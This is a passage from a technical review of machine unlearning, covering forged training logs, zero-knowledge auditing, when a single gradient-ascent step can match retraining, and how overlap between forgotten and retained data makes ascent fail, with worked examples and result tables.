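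These results make it harder to pass off a false training log as genuine. A finished model's weights alone still do not prove unlearning, because the checks also require the intermediate weights and batches. Gradient ascent produces no log of training on the retain set that an auditor could check this way.

### One model and a distribution of models

The forging argument is weaker against definitions that compare distributions. Training with x* and training without it may both be able to produce a certain set of weights, so those weights alone do not show whether x* was used. But the two distributions still differ if one kind of training produces those weights far more often. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a competition to design unlearning methods, compares distributions. An owner who does nothing passes such a test only if x* made almost no difference to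 the distribution.

Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply in the forging paper. They show that if suitable substitutes exist, an owner could reproduce the original distribution of models by choosing batches from the retain set with the right probabilities. But this changes the retraining procedure. The definition compares unlearned models with those produced by ordinary retraining, which draws batches uniformly at random. Specifying how retraining chooses its data therefore answers the objection.

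Anyone who gives this answer also accepts much of what Thudi and colleagues wanted to establish, because indistinguishability is a property of two procedures and nobody can confirm it by inspecting one model. Xu and Strohmer argue that auditing such a guarantee is also difficult because it means comparing a model with a retrained one that is both random and unknown. An auditor can estimate the two distributions by running unlearning and retraining many times, but this takes the computation that unlearning was supposed to avoid. The alternative is to prove a guarantee for the procedure mathematically and then verify that the model's owner followed the procedure. In the forging paper, Thudi and colleagues say that certified methods need this verification too.

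Researchers have begun to build such checks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. It treats forging as a game that an adversary wins by finding a batch of retained data whose gradient is close enough to that of a batch containing deleted data. The proofs are meant to resist this attack.

A proof of this kind could show that an owner applied gradient ascent with a stated step size to a stated forget set, but not that this removed the set's influence. That depends on whether the ascent step brings the model closer to the retrained distribution.

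## Conditions under which one ascent step succeeds

Melamed and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions about the data and the training, a single step of gradient ascent can leave a model very close to the retrained one. They analyze the weights that very long training leads to, rather than the path training takes. For certain networks, these weights are a weighted sum of gradients, with one term for each training example. One ascent step of the right size subtracts an example's term, and so forgets that example.

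### Long training and the maximum margin

The theory covers binary classifiers with labels +1 and −1. The model gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The margin is the score times the correct label y. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the model's confidence in that correct prediction.

Once a model classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction settles down. Lyu and Li in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020 worked out where it settles for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. With tiny training steps and a logistic or exponential loss, the direction approaches a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem:

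minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The name fits because finding the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a fixed length.

A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Every margin is at least 1, and

w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero for any example whose margin exceeds 1. Such an example contributes nothing to the sum, so the right step size for forgetting it is zero.

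### Cancelling one example

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on the forgotten example is ℓ′(q) y ∇f(x), where q is the example's margin and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at that margin. The slope is negative, because the loss falls as the margin grows. An ascent step of size

β = −λ/ℓ′(q)

therefore subtracts exactly λ y ∇f(x), the forgotten example's term. At a margin of 1, this step size is about 2.72λ for the exponential loss and 3.72λ for the logistic loss.

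For example, suppose a linear predictor, f(x) = w·x, is trained on the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all labelled +1. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 1, 1), and every multiplier is 1. Retraining without the third example gives (1, 1, 0). With the exponential loss, the third example's gradient at the trained weights is (0, 0, −0.368), so one ascent step of size e (about 2.72) reaches (1, 1, 0) exactly.

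| Step size | Weights | Cosine similarity to retrained weights | Score on forgotten input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1.36 | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 2.72 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 5.44 | (1, 1, −1) | 0.82 | −1 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. Doubling the correct step leaves the model as far from the retrained direction as taking no step, and the model now mislabels the forgotten input. The update contains no information that identifies (1, 1, 0) as the correct stopping point.

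The ascent step works in this case because it avoids two problems that ascent usually has. First, a training example's gradient shrinks during training, but for a linear predictor it always points along the input, so a larger step can compensate. Second, the error in the expansion of SGD came from terms that multiply one example's Hessian by another's gradient. For a linear predictor, those terms are proportional to the inner product of the two inputs, which is zero here because the inputs are orthogonal.

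### The success criterion

Real training stops before it reaches a stationary point, so Melamed and colleagues use approximate KKT conditions. At an (ε, δ)-approximate KKT point, all margins must still be at least 1, but the weights may differ from the weighted sum by a vector of length up to ε, and λᵢ times the amount by which margin i exceeds 1 may be up to δ.

An unlearning method is then (ε, δ, τ)-successful if, whichever training example it removes, there is an (ε, δ)-approximate KKT point w̃ for the remaining data such that

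cos(w′, w̃) ≥ 1 − τ

where w′ is the unlearned model's weights. The criterion uses only direction because, in a homogeneous network, the length of the weights changes the size of the scores but not their signs. A τ of 0.01 allows an angle of about 8 degrees.

These are not the epsilon and delta of certified unlearning:

| Symbol | In certified unlearning | In this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Limits the ratio of two probabilities | Limits the error in writing the weights as a sum of gradients |
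| δ | Allows a small probability outside that limit | Limits how far contributing examples exceed a margin of 1 |
| τ | Not used | Limits the angle to an approximate KKT point |

Certified methods can also use gradients on the forget set, as *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) does, so the overlap in notation is easy to miss.

### Bounds for linear predictors and two-layer networks

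The theorems assume that every input has a squared length between 0.9 and 1.1 and that different inputs are nearly orthogonal. Let N be the number of training examples and κ a small number that measures how far the data depart from orthogonality. For a linear predictor, no two inputs may have an inner product larger than κ/(4N) in absolute value. For a two-layer network with h hidden neurons, the limit is κ/(4Nh). If the original model is an (ε₁, δ₁)-approximate KKT point for the full dataset, a correctly sized ascent step is successful with these values:

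| Result | Largest κ | ε | δ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, approximate KKT point | 0.1 | ε₁ + ε₁κ/(N − κ) | δ₁ + δ₁κ/(N − κ) + 7.2κ/N | 0 |
| Linear, exact retrained solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | C(√κ + √ε₁ + √δ₁) |
| Two-layer ReLU | 0.01 | ε₁ + 9κε₁/(N − 9κ) + 23κ/√N | δ₁ + 9κδ₁/(N − 9κ) + 22.6κ/N | 82κ/N |

In the top row, with 1,000 examples, κ = 0.05 and ε₁ = δ₁ = 0.01, ascent leaves ε at 0.01 to five decimal places and raises δ only to 0.0104. Without the ascent step, the forgotten example's term would remain in the weights, and ε would be about 1.

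The comparison with the exact retrained solution is more informative, because a linear predictor has only one maximum-margin solution, but the published bound is loose. With the same numbers, the square roots add up to 0.42, and C is an unspecified constant. With 1,000 orthogonal examples, removing one changes the direction so little that the original model already has a τ of 0.0005, far below 0.42. Melamed and colleagues prove that leaving the model unchanged requires a τ of at least about C/N minus a multiple of κ + ε₁, but the subtracted term can cancel the C/N term.

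Another part of the proof shows that each retained example's multiplier differs between the unlearned and retrained models by at most a small multiple of κ + ε₁ + δ₁. Calculating the angle directly from this gives a better bound, with τ of the order of (κ + ε₁ + δ₁)². Ascent then provably beats doing nothing once κ + ε₁ + δ₁ is well below 1/√N, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 examples.

The network in the last row has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Training adjusts only the first layer, while the output weights stay fixed at 1/√h or −1/√h. A small change in the weights can switch a neuron on or off for a retained example, which abruptly changes that example's gradient. The proof handles this by adding a tiny correction, made from the retained inputs, that keeps every neuron on for the same retained examples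 as before. After slight rescaling, the corrected network is an approximate KKT point, and the network that ascent produces lies close to it.

With 1,000 examples and κ at its maximum of 0.01, the step adds 0.007 to ε and 0.0002 to δ, and τ is 0.0008. If all examples contribute equally to the original network and are almost orthogonal, leaving that network unchanged gives a τ of about 0.0005 relative to the network without the forgotten term. The bound on the angle is therefore informative only for κ below about 0.006.

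### Several examples at once

To forget k examples, Melamed and colleagues sum the examples' gradients, each multiplied by its own step size. For linear predictors, this changes the denominators in the bounds on ε and δ from N − κ to N/k − κ. The last term of δ is still 7.2κ/N in the published theorem, but the proof gives 7.2kκ/N. With the proof's term, forgetting 100 of 1,000 examples at κ = 0.05 adds 0.036 to δ rather than 0.00036. They prove a similar extension for two-layer networks.

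Ordinary gradient ascent on a forget set's average loss uses one step size for the whole set. This matches the theorem only if the multiplier λ divided by the steepness of the loss is about the same for every forgotten example. An example with a large margin and λ = 0 should get no step.

### Accuracy on new data

Melamed and colleagues also show that ascent can preserve accuracy on new data when the inputs come from two clusters with opposite centres. In d dimensions, each centre has length d^(−α), with α between 0 and 1/4, and the random noise around it has length about 1. The noise is so much larger than the centres that any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, but their inner product is still slightly positive if they come from the same cluster and slightly negative if they don't.

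Every training example therefore pushes the score of a new input slightly towards the correct label. Subtracting one example's term leaves the others in place, so the original and unlearned networks both classify new inputs correctly with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

The same argument applies to any forget set that leaves at least one training example, so accuracy is not evidence that the step size was right. Doubling the step would probably preserve accuracy too, if enough other examples remained to outweigh the reversed one.

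### How orthogonal the data must be

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. For a linear predictor, the theorem would require every pair of images, scaled to length 1, to have an inner product below 0.0000005. CIFAR-10 cannot meet this requirement, because any set of 50,000 unit vectors in 3,072 dimensions includes a pair with an inner product of at least 0.017, and similarities among real photographs make the inner products larger.

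The condition for two-layer networks is even stricter, and Melamed and colleagues' experiment does not meet it. They trained networks with 400 hidden neurons on ten random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, where the inner product between two of them is typically about 0.03. The theorem allows at most 0.0000006, about 50,000 times less. The bounds in their proof would require more than 10¹⁶ dimensions for the result on two clusters to apply to a network and dataset of this size.

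The experiment still suggests that the conclusion extends beyond the theorem. It varied the step from zero to 1.5 times its theoretical value and measured ε for the retained data, averaged over ten networks. Steps far from the theoretical size gave a larger ε.

Any method that uses only the trained model and the forget set, as plain ascent does, needs some limit on how inputs overlap. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove this in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* with pairs of datasets that produce the same model but need different models after the same deletion. In a version of their example, both datasets contain the input to be forgotten, (0.5, 0), labelled +1. The first dataset also contains (0.5, 0.5), labelled +1, and (−0.5, −0.5), labelled −1. The second instead contains (0.5, −0.5), labelled +1, and (−0.5, 0.5), labelled −1.

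Both datasets have maximum-margin weights of (2, 0). After the deletion, these weights become (1, 1) for one dataset and (1, −1) for the other, which are at right angles. The trained weights and the forgotten example are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which answer is right. The forgotten example has a multiplier of 4 and the others have multipliers of zero, so the ascent step that cancels its term moves the weights to (0, 0). This is wrong for both datasets, and the model can no longer separate the classes.

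From examples like this, Radić and colleagues conclude that no method of this kind can keep linear maximum-margin models useful and also satisfy a fixed indistinguishability bound for every dataset. This does not contradict the theorems on ascent, because they assume nearly orthogonal data, which rules out such examples. Under that assumption, each multiplier of a linear predictor is close to 1/‖x‖² regardless of the other data. Near-orthogonality thus provides information that would otherwise have to come from the retain set.

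A model could store that information instead, but it may have to store far more than ordinary training keeps. Radić and colleagues consider a learner that returns the leftmost positive example on a line. They construct a case with 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 possible positions in which the ordinary model carries 10 bits of information about its data. Supporting nearly exact deletion of up to 100 examples requires about 1,000 bits.

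*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses access to the retain set to restrict updates to directions orthogonal to the gradients of the retained examples. To first order, these updates do not change the model's outputs on those examples. The paper proves that a relaxed version of this method, with a suitable regulariser, gives exact unlearning for linear models and linear networks.

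### Convergence, architecture and optimiser

The theorems need small ε₁ and δ₁, but the direction of the weights can converge very slowly. Suppose two orthogonal inputs, both labelled +1, have lengths 1 and 2. In the maximum-margin solution, the weight along the shorter input is twice the weight along the longer one. If a model minimises the sum of their exponential losses in continuous time, starting from zero, this ratio is 1.54 at time 100 and only 1.82 at time 1,000,000. Melamed and colleagues trained on ten examples for 100,000 epochs and started the first layer from weights 100,000 times smaller than usual, which leaves little of the random starting point in the final weights.

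Many modern architectures are not homogeneous. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, usually breaks homogeneity because the two parts grow at different rates when the weights are scaled. Biases in deeper layers can also break it. The ascent theorems cover only linear predictors and two-layer networks with fixed output weights, and Melamed and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

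Whether the step succeeds also depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation under different norms of the weights. With the Euclidean norm, the KKT conditions make the weights a weighted sum of gradients, but other norms do not guarantee this. For example, if the norm is the largest absolute weight, the maximum-margin separator for the single input (0.8, 0.6) points along (1, 1) rather than along the input. Subtracting another example's gradient from the weights may then not give the retrained solution, even if the inputs are orthogonal.

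### Finding the step size

The correct step size, β = −λ/ℓ′(q), depends heavily on how long the model has trained. In the orthogonal example, more training might take the weights from (1, 1, 1) to (10, 10, 10) without changing their direction. The forgotten example's term is then ten times larger and its loss gradient is about 8,000 times smaller, so the correct step size rises from 2.72 to about 220,000. A step of 2.72 would then change the third weight by only 0.0001.

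An owner could avoid the tiny loss gradient by subtracting λ y ∇f(x) directly, but would need to know λ. For nearly orthogonal data and a linear predictor, 1/‖x‖² is a good estimate of λ. For two-layer networks, the proof only shows that λ is at most 20.4h, which leaves a very wide range. Melamed and colleagues calculated λ for each example in their experiment. In general, this calculation requires the retain set, because it fits the weights as a sum of the gradients of all the training examples.

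### Why meeting the criterion is not enough

Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning. A network trained long enough on the retain set must be close to a KKT point for that set, so an unlearned network far from all such points cannot resemble the retrained one. For nonlinear networks, the criterion is not sufficient. The same data can have many KKT points, so an unlearned network can be close to one without resembling the retrained network.

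Suppose the retained inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. In a network with two ReLU neurons and equal positive output weights, both neurons can respond to both inputs, which gives the score max(x₁ + x₂, 0), or each can respond to a different input, which gives max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). Both networks give each training input a margin of 1, and both are KKT points if the slope of a ReLU at zero is taken to be zero. But for the new input (1, −1), the first network gives a score of 0 and the second gives 1. An unlearned network identical to either one would satisfy the criterion with ε = δ = τ = 0, even if retraining would have produced the other.

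The proof for ascent keeps the same neurons switched on for each retained example. The original training run, which included the forgotten example, determined that pattern, and retraining might have produced a different one. The theorem shows that the forgotten example's own term is gone, but the example may still influence how the network represents the others.

Deletion can require a model to learn something new. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, construct a dataset with two signals for the label. One is a shortcut that works for every example. The other is the sign of the product of two numbers, which matches the label in the retain set and is reversed in the forget set. The inputs are scaled so that the product's contributions cancel over the full dataset, however small a fraction of it the forget set is. The original model therefore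 learns only the shortcut, while a model retrained on the retain set comes to rely mainly on the product.

No single term in the original model's weights accounts for this difference. Repeated ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the feature that the original model lacked, because raising the loss on the reversed examples teaches the model the product's correct sign. But Dolgova and colleagues prove that this takes almost as long as retraining if the starting weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough. The single-step theory doesn't cover their network, which is not homogeneous because its score is linear in some weights and quadratic in others.

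Even for linear predictors, where the maximum-margin solution is unique, the criterion does not imply indistinguishability. In the orthogonal example, suppose the original model reaches (1, 1, 1) by minimising the average exponential loss from zero. Retraining on the two retained examples for the same length of time gives about (1.27, 1.27, 0), because each example now makes up a larger share of the average. Ascent gives (1, 1, 0). The cosine similarity is 1, but anyone who can see the weights can tell the retrained model from the unlearned one. Both procedures are deterministic, so their outputs are (epsilon, delta)-indistinguishable only if delta is 1. Melamed and colleagues consider distributional guarantees often too stringent, and leave the connection between their criterion and differential privacy or membership inference to future work.

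## Ascent when forgotten and retained data are related

The theorem that one ascent step can succeed assumes inputs that barely overlap, but real datasets contain many similar examples. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that this similarity may be a central reason ascent fails. If the forget and retain sets are statistically related, a change that worsens the model on one tends to worsen it on the other. Their theory covers random forget sets, logistic regression and a network with two weights.

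### Random forget sets

Suppose the owner picks the forget set at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples has never seen them, so for that model they are a fresh sample from the same population as the test data. Each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such results can stray from its expected value. For any gap ε,

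P(|test accuracy − forget-set accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples and test accuracy means accuracy over the whole population. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more is at most about 1.3%. With 100 examples, the bound for the same gap is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

If the retrained model gets 95% of test examples right, it should also get about 95% of a large random forget set right. The original model may get all of that set right, so unlearning should lower accuracy on it by about five points. Ascent that lowers accuracy to 50% has gone far past that target.

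The bound describes only the retrained model, so it does not support the claim by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that unlearning random sets is impossible without degrading the model. An ascent run that happened to stop at 95% accuracy would be consistent with the bound. The bound also does not identify which 5% of the examples the model should get wrong. The paper adds that the same reasoning extends to other metrics, but Hoeffding's inequality requires values within a fixed range, and the usual classification loss has no upper limit.

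### Logistic regression with shared coordinates

For logistic regression, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compare the weights that minimise three objectives. They use the exponential loss as a simpler stand-in for the logistic loss:

Original: (1/|D|) Σ e^(−y w·x) over D + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Retrained: (1/|R|) Σ e^(−y w·x) over R + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Descent-ascent: (1/|R|) Σ e^(−y w·x) over R − (1/|F|) Σ e^(−y w·x) over F + (λ/2)‖w‖²

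D is the full dataset. Here λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, whereas in the maximum-margin theory it is a multiplier. Each sum is divided by the number of examples in it, so if the owner forgets 200 examples and keeps 800, each forgotten example counts four times as much in descent-ascent as each retained one.

To make the problem solvable, they divide the data into groups that use separate coordinates, and assume that an input's value on its coordinate always equals its label. Every example in group j then has the same loss, e^(−wⱼ). Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation of the form w e^w = z, and the Lambert function W(z) is by definition its solution. For a group with Rⱼ retained and Fⱼ forgotten examples, the weights are

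original: W((Rⱼ + Fⱼ)/(λ|D|))

retrained: W(Rⱼ/(λ|R|))

descent-ascent: W((Rⱼ/|R| − Fⱼ/|F|)/λ)

Suppose there is only one group, with 800 retained and 200 forgotten examples, and λ is 0.1. The original and retrained weights are both W(10), or about 1.75, because the forgotten examples carry the same information as the retained ones. But the two averages in the descent-ascent objective cancel, leaving only the penalty, which drives the weight to 0. The model then gives every input a score of zero, so it can no longer distinguish the two labels.

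Weaker regularisation increases the damage. At λ = 0.001, the original and retrained weights are both about 5.2, while descent-ascent still drives the weight to 0. This distance grows without limit as λ shrinks, though only logarithmically.

With several groups, the result depends on how many examples each group loses. The table applies the formulas to a dataset of three groups, again with 800 retained examples, 200 forgotten ones and λ = 0.1.

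| Group | Retained | Forgotten | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| B | 400 | 80 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| C | 100 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.65 | No finite value |

The whole dataset loses 20% of its examples, but group B loses only 17%, so group B's share of the data rises from 48% to 50%, and retraining makes its weight slightly larger. Descent-ascent makes the weight smaller, so every step takes it further from the retrained value and early stopping cannot help. Group C loses more than half its examples, so its retrained weight is smaller. Descent-ascent moves this weight in the right direction, but the weight passes 0.65 and continues towards minus infinity.

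Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the descent-ascent and retrained weights lie on opposite sides of the original weight when

|F|²/(|R|(|F| + |D|)) ≤ Fⱼ/Rⱼ ≤ |F|/|R|

For this dataset, group B's ratio of 0.2 falls within the range of 0.042 to 0.25. Only the upper limit appears in the paper's main text, but both are necessary for the proof. The result applies to one weight at a time, but in this example the first steps of descent-ascent bring the model as a whole closer to the retrained one, because the improvement in group C outweighs the damage in group B.

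### Inputs that partly overlap

Examples can also be related without having the same value in any coordinate. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues consider retained inputs (1, s) and forgotten inputs (s, 1), all with the same label, where s between 0 and 1 sets the overlap. The retrained weights point along the retained input, so the retrained model's score on the forgotten input is its score on the retained input multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two inputs, 2s/(1 + s²). At s = 0.5, the similarity is 0.8, so a model that never saw the forgotten input would still label it correctly, with 80% of the score it gives the retained input.

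Suppose 400 of the 800 retained examples and 40 of the 200 forgotten ones are of this kind, with λ = 0.1. Retraining raises the score on the retained input from 1.38 to 1.46 and the score on the forgotten input from 1.161 to 1.165. Descent-ascent lowers both scores from the first step.

The original and descent-ascent weights have no known exact solution in this case, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues bound them and calculate numerically when descent-ascent is certain to be harmful. The range of forget-set sizes where it is certain to be harmful is usually large, and it widens as the owner forgets a larger fraction of the data.

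### Adding a duplicate to the success theorem

These results do not contradict Melamed and colleagues' theorem, because duplicates violate its assumptions. For example, a linear predictor might be trained on the inputs e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), plus a second copy of e₁, all labelled +1. Its owner must then forget the second copy.

The maximum-margin weights are (1, 1) with or without the forgotten copy of e₁, so retraining without it changes nothing. The multipliers of the two copies add up to the first weight, so each is 1/2 if they are equal. The original model already has the retrained direction, but ascent that cancels the forgotten copy's term changes the weights to (1/2, 1), which is about 18 degrees away.

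For three examples, the theorem allows inner products of at most 0.008 between different inputs, but the two copies have an inner product of 1. The multipliers are also not unique here, because the maximum-margin conditions require only that the two copies' multipliers add up to 1. Giving the forgotten copy a multiplier of 0 is equally valid and makes the correct step size zero, but to choose this value the owner would have to know that the retain set contains a duplicate.

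The damage depends on how many copies of e₁ remain. Ascent lowers the first weight only to 0.9 if one of ten copies is forgotten, but to 0.1 if nine are. Retraining would leave it at 1 in both cases.

MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, comes close to this situation. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report that many of its images are near-duplicates. When they retrained a model without 10% of the training data, its predictions matched the original model's about as closely on the forgotten digits as on the retained ones. They warn that an unlearning method can appear to succeed on MNIST by doing almost nothing.

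### A minimum that fine-tuning cannot leave

If ascent damages the model, the owner might hope to repair it by fine-tuning on the retain set. That works for a convex loss, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use a tiny nonlinear network to show how it can fail elsewhere. The network has two weights, a and b, and its output is a sigmoid function of ax + bx². Its training data are clusters of identical points:

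| Position x | Label | Copies in full dataset | Copies after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 |

The network cannot classify all four clusters correctly. The original model misclassifies only the single point at x = 3 and gets 13 of 14 right. After two points at x = 4 are deleted, the same boundary gets 11 of 12 right and is still the best choice, so retraining keeps it.

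In descent-ascent, the loss terms of the two forgotten points at x = 4 exactly cancel those of the two retained points there, so the objective doesn't depend on the model's output at x = 4. The best boundary for the other ten retained points classifies them all correctly but misclassifies the two at x = 4, so the model gets 10 of the 12 retained points right. Fine-tuning may then have no effect, because a sigmoid is almost flat far from the boundary, and the misclassified points have gradients too close to zero to move the boundary back.

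This argument weights every mistake equally, but the published loss does not. The network's outputs lie between 0 and 1 while the labels are −1 and 1, so with squared error a misclassified negative can add as much as 3 to the loss and a misclassified positive at most 1. Retraining under that loss would also favor misclassifying the two positives. The mechanism works if both kinds of mistake add the same amount to the loss and the weight penalty is weak enough for the outputs to reach the flat part of the sigmoid.

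None of these results is a theorem about deep networks. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that more complex models or methods might avoid the problem, and that extending their theory to multi-layer networks would be technically challenging. Their evidence about deep networks comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), incorrectly credits them with a proof that ascent systematically fails in overparameterised networks and leaves the networks' internal representations largely intact.

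### Early stopping and smaller steps

A common precaution is to take smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does this to limit instability, setting the forget set's step size to a fixed fraction of the retain set's. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that changing the ratio of the step sizes only reweights the objective, and that a counterexample exists for every ratio.

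They are right, but the counterexamples become more extreme as the ascent steps shrink. In the four-cluster example, the contributions at x = 4 cancel when the number of retained copies equals the number of forgotten copies times the ratio of ascent to descent step size. If the ascent steps are a tenth as large as the descent steps, they cancel only when the owner forgets ten copies for every one retained.

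In the logistic-regression model with small learning rates, alternating the two kinds of step has almost the same effect as combining them and doubling the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect of the weighting exactly for linear regression. They minimise the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, and show that in general the result matches the retrained model only when ρ is zero. The earlier one-weight model, with squared loss and data points 4, 1 and 1, shows the pattern. Its minimum is 2 for the full dataset and 1 without the 4. With an ascent term of weight ρ, the minimum is

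w = 1 − 3 × (ρ/2)/(1 − ρ/2)

| Ascent weight ρ | Final weight | Distance from retrained weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |

At ρ = 0.1, the descent term brings the result much closer to the retrained weight than the original model was. Descent on the retain set alone would reach the retrained weight exactly. For a convex problem, an ascent term may change how quickly the model moves, but once training has converged it only adds error.

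The general formula has the same form, with the retrained model's errors on the forget set in place of the 3 and ρ times a matrix in place of ρ/2. Zhao and colleagues call this matrix forget self-leverage, and it measures how distinctive the forgotten examples are given the retained ones. A second matrix, retain cross-leverage, describes how far changes aimed at the forgotten examples spread to the retained ones. The spread is large for duplicates and almost zero for inputs orthogonal to the retained data.

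For neural networks the formula is an approximation. Zhao and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on a classifier trained on fixed CIFAR-10 features. For three methods that combine ascent-like and descent terms, predicted and actual changes in output correlated at 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained examples. However, they used small ascent weights and followed each solution outwards from the retrained model. A model owner has to start from the original model, and they found that this can lead to a different solution, where the prediction fails.

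The owner could also stop after a very small amount of ascent. A simple argument suggests that this helps if the loss is convex and the original model is at its exact minimum. The total gradient there is zero, so the forget set's gradient is the opposite of the combined gradient of the retained examples and the penalty. A gradient ascent step on the forget loss therefore descends the rest of the objective, and a small enough step moves the weights closer to the minimum for the retained data.

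Group B seems to contradict this, since its weight moves the wrong way from the start. The difference comes from how strong the penalty is after deletion. Zhao and colleagues keep dividing the retain loss by the size of the full dataset, which strengthens the penalty relative to the average loss. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues divide by the size of the retain set, which leaves the penalty's relative strength unchanged. In the single-group example, the first convention gives a retrained weight of W(8), about 1.61, instead of 1.75, so ascent from 1.75 starts in the right direction and overshoots later.

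Standard training code averages the loss over each batch, so an owner who retrains with the same code and weight decay is usually following the second convention. The result for group B is therefore relevant in practice, but it depends on the penalty as well as on the overlap in the data.

### Harm to similar examples

In larger models, overlap appears as a relationship between gradients. A small ascent step of size β on the forget set changes the retain loss by about

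β ∇L(w; F) · ∇L(w; R)

If the dot product of the forget-set and retain-set gradients is positive, raising the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retain set. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this dot product determines the smallest possible drop in performance on retained data for a given amount of forgetting, measured by the increase in loss on the forget set. A positive value also means that the model is not at an exact minimum of the unpenalised loss, because the two gradients would point in opposite directions there.

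The overlap depends on the model as well as the data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after it has fitted its training data. The correlation between forget and retain gradients was at least 0.99 before grokking and between 0.43 and 0.52 afterwards. The paper reports that unlearning worked 40% to 90% better in the grokked models.

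An average over the retain set can hide which examples are harmed. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. In one experiment, they trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes and then unlearned aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish were the adjacent set, and the remaining 95 kinds of image were the remote set. The table gives test accuracy before and after gradient ascent for CIFAR-100 and two other datasets.

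| Forget set | Model | Forgotten | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish, CIFAR-100 | Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Aquarium fish, CIFAR-100 | After ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| Dogs among mammals, Tiny ImageNet | Original | 89.4% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Dogs among mammals, Tiny ImageNet | After ascent | 1.6% | 16.6% | 75.9% |
| Part of one class, CelebA faces | Original | 81.4% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
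| Part of one class, CelebA faces | After ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.2% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 21 points on other fish, but by only about 5 points on average across all retained data. On CelebA, the model stopped recognising the whole class that contained the forgotten faces, while accuracy on the other three classes rose slightly.

Cheng and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on remote examples at its original level. The second lowers the loss on adjacent examples, using updates stripped of the directions that would change the other two losses.

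When only the average forget-set loss was held constant, the model began to classify some forgotten images correctly again, while very high losses on others kept the average constant. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses across the forget set. On CIFAR-100, the full method reduced test accuracy on aquarium fish to 2.3% while keeping it at 78.2% on other fish and 81.1% on remote images.

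Much of the damage to neighbouring examples is therefore avoidable if the owner has the retain set and knows which examples are related. But the stated aim of Cheng and colleagues is to make accuracy on the forget set as low as possible, not to match a retrained model. A retrained model would probably still classify many aquarium fish as fish, so their accuracy of 2.3% may be further from the retrained model's than the 56% that plain ascent reached.

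### Features that retraining would keep

Overlap between forgotten and retained data also affects which features a network learns. Dolgova and colleagues' shortcut example showed that a retrained model can learn something the original model lacked. They also tested this on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. They removed one kind of image from each of the 20 broad classes, a fifth of the data, so the retain set still contained images closely related to every forgotten one.

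They found the main patterns in how the layer just before the output responds to a set of images, and counted those that recurred across 20 retrained models as features. They then measured how much of the retrained models' features, weighted by strength, had no good match in the unlearned models. A score of zero means that no features are missing.

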